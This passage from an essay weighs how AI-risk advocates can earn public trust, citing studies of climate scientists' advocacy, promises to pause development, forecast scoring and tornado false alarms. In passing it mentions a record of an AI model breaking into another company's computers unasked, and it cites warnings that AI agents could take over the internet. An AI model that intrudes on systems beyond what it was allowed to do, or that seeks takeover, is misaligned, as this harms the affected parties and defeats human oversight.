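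Advocates can also ask others to do only what they already do themselves. *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists* (van Sebille, Weel and colleagues, 2026) compared two short texts by a fictional ecology professor in a survey of 996 Dutch adults. In the neutral text, he explained that replacing garden tiles with plants would cool large cities by about half a degree. In the other, he added that he had removed the tiles from his own garden, told everyone to do the same and called for government support. Readers found him slightly more credible in the second text, mostly because he seemed more sensitive.

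The gain was small, since average credibility was between 5.1 and 5.3 on a 7-point scale in every version. The same text combined the professor's example, his recommendation and his more personal tone, so the experiment cannot show which of them helped. Readers with gardens did not generally feel more called to act.

Where one person's example achieves little, an advocate can ask for a rule that binds everyone, including herself. This shows sincerity only if the rule would be a real burden to her. In a reply to Nathan Calvin that Zvi reproduces, Amodei points out that in June 2026 he called for the government to have the power to block model releases, and says that people attacked the company intensely for it. Such a power would cover Anthropic's own models, but how much it would burden the company depends heavily on when the government could use it, and the company's later draft bill set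 a very high bar. Critics could ask Anthropic which of its past releases the bill would have delayed. If the answer is none, supporting the bill is weak evidence of how much the company would give up.

### The risk of looking holier than the audience

An advocate's good conduct can seem like a reproach, particularly when the advocate talks about duty. Researchers at the University of Geneva analysed 71 studies with 216,000 participants to compare 15 ways of communicating about climate change. According to Swissinfo's *Emotions beat facts at promoting climate action, says study*, almost all had some positive effect. The exception was appeals to individual and collective responsibility, which did little or nothing and could even provoke mistrust.

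People may also suspect an advocate of hypocrisy without any evidence of it. In *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism*, Thürmer, Braid and colleagues (2026) showed 491 Americans profiles of two environmental scientists. One attended rallies and wrote to politicians, while the other gave interviews and public lectures. Participants rated the activist as slightly less competent and more hypocritical, but no less persuasive. The activist also seemed more hypocritical in a second study, with 636 participants, in which the activist had been arrested for blocking a train and the other scientist only taught and did research.

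Neither description of the activist mentioned her doing anything that contradicted her advice. Getting arrested is a personal sacrifice that signals sincerity, yet it did not protect her from suspicion of hypocrisy. Participants may have assumed that anyone who takes a moral stand in public has something to hide. If so, they did not assume it very strongly, since the two scientists' combined hypocrisy ratings averaged 2.9 out of 7 in the first study and 2.1 in the second.

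Someone who accuses AI researchers of gambling with human lives should expect the same suspicion, even if she has never used a chatbot. She can probably reduce it by spending more time on what a law should require and less on who is to blame.

### Letting listeners check

Advocates depend less on trust if they begin with evidence that others can test. Climate campaigners can point to more than a century of thermometer readings, but the best evidence about AI often concerns unreleased models, which only their makers can use. A company that wants people to share its fears should therefore publish the evidence behind them, with enough detail for others to repeat the tests. It should also publish reassuring results, or readers will reasonably suspect that it selected the alarming ones.

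Publishing evidence won't settle everything. A record of a model breaking into another company's computers shows that models can do this without being asked. The claim that a later model could kill everyone is still a forecast, so listeners have to judge the argument for it.

Disclosing financial interests and other ties lets listeners decide how far to discount a warning. Van Sebille and colleagues cite earlier research in which people trusted a scientist less for writing persuasively, but not when the scientist was open about the motive. But disclosure can also backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) had advisers help other people estimate the value of a jar of coins, and paid some advisers more if the estimates were high. Advisers who had to disclose this incentive gave more inflated advice than those who did not, and the people they advised didn't discount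 it enough.

Executives at AI companies should disclose their shares, but listeners should not treat the disclosure as a reason to trust them. Critics of the companies also have ties to disclose, since many AI safety organisations depend on donors who already believe in the danger.

It may also help if people with no stake speak first. When a chief executive announces a danger and a professor then agrees, the professor can seem to be repeating the executive, even if she reached her view independently years before. If she speaks first, listeners can judge her argument before they have to consider anyone's financial interests. But outsiders often know less about the newest AI models, and many people who know a lot about them have worked for the companies or taken their money. One solution is for the companies to supply data and for outside scientists such as Yoshua Bengio to interpret it.

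### Do scientists lose trust by taking a position?

Relying on outside scientists would be less useful if they lost the public's trust by speaking up. In the summer of 2014, John Kotcher and his colleagues at George Mason University tested whether this happens with more than 1,200 American adults. Each participant read a biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dr. Dave Wilson, and one of his Facebook posts, according to The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public’s trust*. Eos' *Scientist credibility unhurt by climate advocacy, study suggests* reports that the posts reflected six levels of advocacy.

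Only one of the six posts, a call for more nuclear power, damaged Wilson's credibility. The climate scientist Simon Donner welcomed the results, but in *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017), the publisher's announcement of the study, he cautioned scientists against taking them as a "green light" to say anything without thinking about the consequences.

Party politics is much riskier. In *Politicized Scientists*, Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2024) showed invented profiles of academics, with political posts based on real tweets, to 1,700 Americans. The table gives the penalties compared with a politically neutral scientist.

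| The scientist's posts | Loss of credibility | Loss of willingness to read the scientist's opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly Republican | 39% | 42% |
| Moderately Republican | 9% | 8% |
| Moderately Democratic | 7% | 4.5% |
| Strongly Democratic | 11% | 10.7% |

These averages hide a partisan split. Democrats trusted neutral and Democratic-leaning scientists about equally, but trusted Republican-leaning ones less. Republicans generally preferred a moderately Republican scientist. The main findings held up in a second sample of 2,000 people. The 128 scientists surveyed by Alabrese and colleagues expected a larger penalty than the experiment had found.

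Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, tested how a real endorsement affected trust in the scientific journal that made it. *Nature* had backed Joe Biden for president in 2020. The following summer, about half of 4,260 Americans read about the endorsement, while the others read about the journal's new page design. Donald Trump's supporters who read about the endorsement considered *Nature* less well informed, by 0.85 standard deviations, than those who did not. They were also less likely to ask for the journal's article on Covid-19 vaccines (23 percent did, compared with 37 percent). The endorsement raised trust among Biden's supporters only slightly and did not noticeably change opinions of either candidate.

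The results for protest are less consistent. In *Out of the labs and into the streets*, Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025) had 2,856 Americans read about a protest against oil and gas drilling. In some versions an environmental scientist endorsed the protest, and in others he took part. Taking part neither reduced his credibility nor increased support for the protesters' policy. Thürmer and colleagues, who did find a loss of credibility, object that the experiment had no version in which the scientist did neither. If endorsing a protest and joining it are equally damaging, comparing the two would not reveal the damage.

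The findings on scientists differ partly because the studies used different comparisons. Thürmer and colleagues may also have exaggerated the penalty for activism by having each participant rate an activist and a non-activist one after the other, which draws attention to the contrast. In their first study, the non-activist also described himself as a neutral expert, so participants may have rated him more highly because of that claim.

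Another reason is that researchers use "advocacy" for very different acts. *Controversy matters* explains that some scholars think a scientist is either an advocate or not, while others see a continuum from objective to subjective statements. Recommending garden plants offends hardly anyone, recommending nuclear power offends some people, and endorsing a presidential candidate offends nearly half the country. Surprise also matters, since the endorsement of Biden lowered trust two to three times as much among Trump supporters who had thought it very unlikely as among those who were sure it had happened.

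Audiences also disagree about whether scientists should influence policy. In the 2017 survey by Attari and colleagues, participants who strongly agreed that climate researchers need to influence policy rated the researcher's credibility about 0.69 points higher than those who strongly disagreed, after allowing for their other opinions. His wasteful house lowered his rating by only 0.42 points on the same scale. But participants gave their opinion about influencing policy after rating him, so some may have based it on what they thought of him.

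*Climate advocacy and activism by scientists*, a 2026 review by Finnerty, Sachisthal and colleagues, found no consistent evidence that advocacy strengthens or undermines scientists' credibility, according to Lancaster University's *Insight into scientific advocacy on climate change*. This is a fair summary for policy advocacy, but scientists who reveal their political party do seem to lose trust. Scientists may also care about what other scientists think of them. *Advocacy*, a study based on interviews with 47 climate scientists, points out that advocacy could harm a scientist's standing with peers, who are the only people able to assess the objectivity of the work.

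Two of the experiments measured belief in the danger itself. Zhang asked participants whether human-caused climate change is real. The endorsement greatly reduced Trump supporters' trust in *Nature* but had almost no effect on their answers to this question (0.02 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance). This suggests that people can lose trust in a messenger without changing their minds about a danger they have heard of from many sources. In an experiment by Friedman that Dablander and colleagues describe, undergraduates saw a greater risk to humanity when an environmental scientist had engaged in civil disobedience than when the scientist only urged people to act. Few of those students were Republicans, so the result may not hold for the wider public.

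None of these experiments concerned AI, and most prominent AI advocates work in the industry, not at universities. Still, these advocates would probably do better to argue for particular policies than to endorse candidates, because a warning about AI loses much of its audience if people see it as partisan.

### "We will stop if others do"

A company that says competition forces it to continue can show that it means this by promising to stop if its rivals do. One of the hunger strikers wanted Google DeepMind to make such a promise. But an insincere company could also make it if it expected its rivals to carry on, because it wouldn't expect to have to stop.

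The promise means more once rivals make it too, because the company might then actually have to stop. To keep each company from waiting for the others to sign first, they can agree that the promise binds no one until enough of them have signed. The Paris Agreement, for example, took effect only after at least 55 countries producing at least 55 percent of the world's emissions had joined.

The wording of a promise to stop if others do determines whether anyone can check it. "If everyone stops" could leave the companies waiting forever for one small laboratory abroad, so the agreement has to name the companies that must stop. It also has to define stopping, for example as training no model with more than a stated amount of computing power, and say whether companies may still use existing models for research. Someone other than the company making the promise must decide whether the others have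 stopped. Outsiders cannot check Amodei's statement that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely, because they cannot observe that belief.

A company can also easily withdraw a promise if no one else has to consent, as Anthropic could with its pledge to pause. A contract with other companies would be harder to get out of, and a law harder still. Even a voluntary promise would be more credible if the company had to give a year's notice before changing it, since outsiders would have time to object.

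Each company also needs to know that the others are not training models in secret. Suppose that inspectors check a random tenth of a company's computing clusters every week, and that a secret training run occupies one cluster. The run has a 90 percent chance of going unnoticed for one week, about 66 percent for four weeks, and about 6 percent for six months. Inspection works much better against the long runs that produce the most capable models than against short experiments. This assumes that the inspectors know where all the clusters are and can recognise a forbidden run.

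The evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could do some of this work. Listeners should ask who pays them, what they can see and whether they can publish without the company's permission. An evaluator that depends on the company's goodwill for access has a reason to soften its criticism.

A reviewer's mixed verdict is a reassuring sign of independence, because a company that chose its reviewer for publicity would have preferred a review without criticism. According to Zvi's October post on Anthropic, METR questioned the methodology of a risk report but agreed that the risk was low.

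Outside evaluators are most useful for checking claims about what a company is doing now, such as whether it is keeping to a 14-day delay. They can also test its assurances that a model is safe. Their access gives them little special insight into whether a model nobody has built yet will cause a catastrophe.

### Forecasts that can turn out wrong

A warning is easier to judge later if it includes a probability and a date. In November 2026, after METR reported on how fast AI was accelerating AI research, many people revised their forecasts. Zvi reports that Daniel Kokotajlo's baseline scenario now included an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, in 2027. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, saw a "material risk of AI takeover in the next 6-12 months".

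Zvi expects that if 2027 passes without upheaval, some critics will call these forecasters discredited and use that to dismiss all concern about AI. He thinks the forecasters should lose some credibility, but only about as much as the election forecaster Nate Silver would have lost if Hillary Clinton had won in 2016. Silver gave Trump about a 29 percent chance when others gave him 1 percent. A Clinton victory would have been only about 1.4 times as likely under the others' forecast as under Silver's (99 percent against 71), while Trump's victory was about 29 times as likely under Silver's.

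Whether the comparison fits depends on the probability the forecaster gave. Suppose a forecaster expects upheaval by the end of 2027, a sceptic gives it a 5 percent chance, and a listener thinks each is equally likely to have the right model of the world.

| Forecaster's probability of upheaval by the end of 2027 | Listener's confidence in the forecaster if nothing happens | Listener's confidence in the forecaster if it does |
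|---|---|---|
| 10% | 49% | 67% |
| 50% | 34% | 91% |
| 95% | 5% | 95% |

If a year passes without the predicted catastrophe, a forecaster who gave it a 10 percent chance should lose almost none of the listener's confidence, while one who gave it 95 percent should lose most of it. Christiano's "material risk" could mean 3 percent or 30 percent, so nobody can say how much a quiet year should count against him. "Baseline scenario" is not much clearer. Someone who gives 2027 a 30 percent chance and every other year less can call 2027 the most likely year while still thinking the event probably won't happen then. Amodei's September warning that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months has a date, but "could" makes it almost impossible to refute.

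Zvi also points out that events will happen later than even a well-calibrated forecaster's median date about half the time. Someone who revises a forecast often will eventually give an unusually early date, and the event will usually come later than that, so critics who quote only the earliest date are being unfair. But frequent revision also lets a forecaster keep postponing the predicted catastrophe. To be fair to both sides, forecasters should keep every old forecast public and accept a score for each.

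Advocates should also say in advance what would change their minds. A researcher might write, for example, "If no AI system can do a month of research without human help by the end of 2028, I will halve my estimate." She should name someone else to decide whether that has happened. Sceptics should do the same, because if they never say what would worry them, no one can show that they are wrong either.

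### False alarms

People who issue warnings fear that false alarms will teach the public to ignore later warnings. The best field evidence comes from tornadoes, because forecasters issue many warnings and soon learn which were right. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared American tornadoes in areas with different false-alarm rates. Where the rate was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed between 12 and 29 percent more people than otherwise expected. This is consistent with people being slower to take shelter after hearing many false alarms, although the areas may have differed in other ways. Later surveys have disagreed about whether people exposed to more false alarms respond less.

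Yet about three out of four American tornado warnings in that period were false alarms, and forecasters were right to issue them. A cheap precaution, such as flood insurance, can make sense against an unlikely danger. If going to the basement costs a family the equivalent of $50 and would save it from a $50,000 loss, it should go whenever the chance of that loss is above one in a thousand, so a warning could be wrong 99 times out of 100 and still deserve attention.

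The same reasoning could justify acting on an unlikely AI catastrophe, but the public would tolerate far fewer false alarms. Going to the basement takes minutes, while pausing AI development for a year could delay useful medicines and cost companies billions. Advocates who want a long pause therefore need a better record, or stronger evidence, than those who ask only for tests and reporting rules, which would do little harm if the danger were not real.

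The evidence from tornadoes also applies poorly to dangers that can happen only once. Tornado warnings come true often enough for people to see the damage and remember why they listen. No one would survive human extinction to see that a warning of it was right, so every past warning will look like a false alarm to anyone alive.

A run of years without catastrophe is weaker evidence against a warning than it seems. Suppose one forecaster gives a catastrophe a 2 percent chance each year and another gives it 0.1 percent. The first would give ten quiet years in a row an 82 percent chance, and the second would give them a 99 percent chance. After those ten years, a listener who initially thought the two equally likely to be right should still give the more worried forecaster a 45 percent chance of being right. But a single quiet year would refute a forecaster who had said that catastrophe was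 certain within twelve months.

The main forecast may never have a useful test, so listeners should judge advocates by smaller predictions that can be checked sooner. Zvi says people worried about AI have been "shockingly accurate" about its progress and their critics have usually been wrong. He is one of the worried people, so someone neutral should check his claim against forecasts from both sides. ExxonMobil's scientists, for example, predicted that human-caused warming would become detectable around 2000. Anyone who knew of that forecast could have checked it decades before the worst effects were due.
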